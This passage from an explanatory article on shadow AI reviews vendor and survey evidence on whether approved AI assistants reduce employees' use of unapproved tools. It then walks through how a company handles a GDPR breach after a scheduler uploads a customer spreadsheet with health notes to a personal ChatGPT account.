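Netskope also found that violations of data rules doubled while prompts grew sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Approved accounts could be part of the reason, but Netskope thinks the more likely explanation is that many companies have no rules that would detect a violation. The data have no comparison group of companies that didn't buy licences, so they can't separate the effect of an approved tool from the effects of blocking, training or a change in Netskope's customers.

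Verizon's figure for users on non-corporate accounts fell much less, from 72% to 67%. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #493* (2026) reports that sending data to unapproved AI tools became the third most common harmful act by insiders without malicious intent in Verizon's data loss prevention records, and that its share rose fourfold.

The most dramatic claim is in Aona AI's *How an Australian Healthcare Organisation Reduced Shadow AI by 92.8%*. The customer is anonymous, and Aona AI did the measuring while its own software blocked or redirected prompts. Blocking unapproved prompts should reduce them, at least on computers running the software. The case therefore supports blocking but doesn't show what effect an approved assistant has by itself.

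Surveys of attitudes offer a little more support for providing an approved tool. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use unapproved tools when the company offers no approved one, so offering one removes that excuse. *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, published by Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative, found that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% did so every week. Providing an approved assistant is sensible, since staff will use something, but a company should not expect it to end shadow AI.

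### After a suspected upload: one customer file

Suppose a kitchen company in Ireland has a spreadsheet of 1,200 customers with names, addresses, phone numbers and delivery notes. In 35 of the notes, someone has written that the customer is ill or uses a wheelchair. On Monday a scheduler uploads the file to her personal ChatGPT account to group the deliveries by county. On Tuesday at 9:00 she mentions the upload to her manager.

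*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) advises companies to verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the risk and assess whether they have to notify anyone. The manager first has to find out what went where, including which version of the file the employee shared, whether it included the notes column and whether training was switched on in the account. The manager also needs to know whether she shared a link to the chat, rated an answer or used a browser extension that can read the page. The company can't look inside a personal account, so it depends on her to answer honestly and show the screen. Threatening to dismiss her at this point would make that less likely. The Australian government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises making it safe for people to be open about their use of AI.

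Next, the company has to save the evidence before anyone deletes anything. The scheduler exports the chat, and the company saves a copy of the file, the time of the upload and any network records in a folder that only the investigators can open. If she deleted the chat first, nobody could later prove whether the notes column was in it.

Then she switches off any shared link, turns off training, and deletes the chat and the copy of the spreadsheet in her ChatGPT Library. The company asks OpenAI to confirm the erasure. If a customer has threatened to sue, the company should ask its lawyers before she deletes anything, since the chat could be evidence.

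The upload probably counts as a breach, even though nobody stole the data, because the company had no contract with OpenAI covering that account. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the company has 72 hours from when the manager heard about the upload to notify the authority, which gives it until Friday at 9:00. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must keep a record of it. If the risk to customers is likely to be high, it must tell them too.

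| What the manager finds | Report to the authority? | Tell the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| No notes column, training off, no shared link, everything deleted on Tuesday | Arguably not, but record the decision | Probably not |
| Notes column included and training on | Probably, because of the health details | Depends on how sensitive the 35 notes are |
| A shared link to the chat, which she posted in a drivers' group with outside members | Yes | Probably, starting with the 35 |

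The manager should report by Friday even if some answers are missing, since the law allows a company to supply details later. Other rules could apply to customers in other countries. A builder that sent its clients to the kitchen company may also have a contract that requires notice within a day or two. That contract may cover the clients' order prices, which data protection law would treat as a minor detail.

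The scheduler still has deliveries to group the following Monday. She will probably be tempted to do the same thing again unless the company gives her an approved tool that can sort a spreadsheet by county, or a version of the file without the notes and phone numbers.
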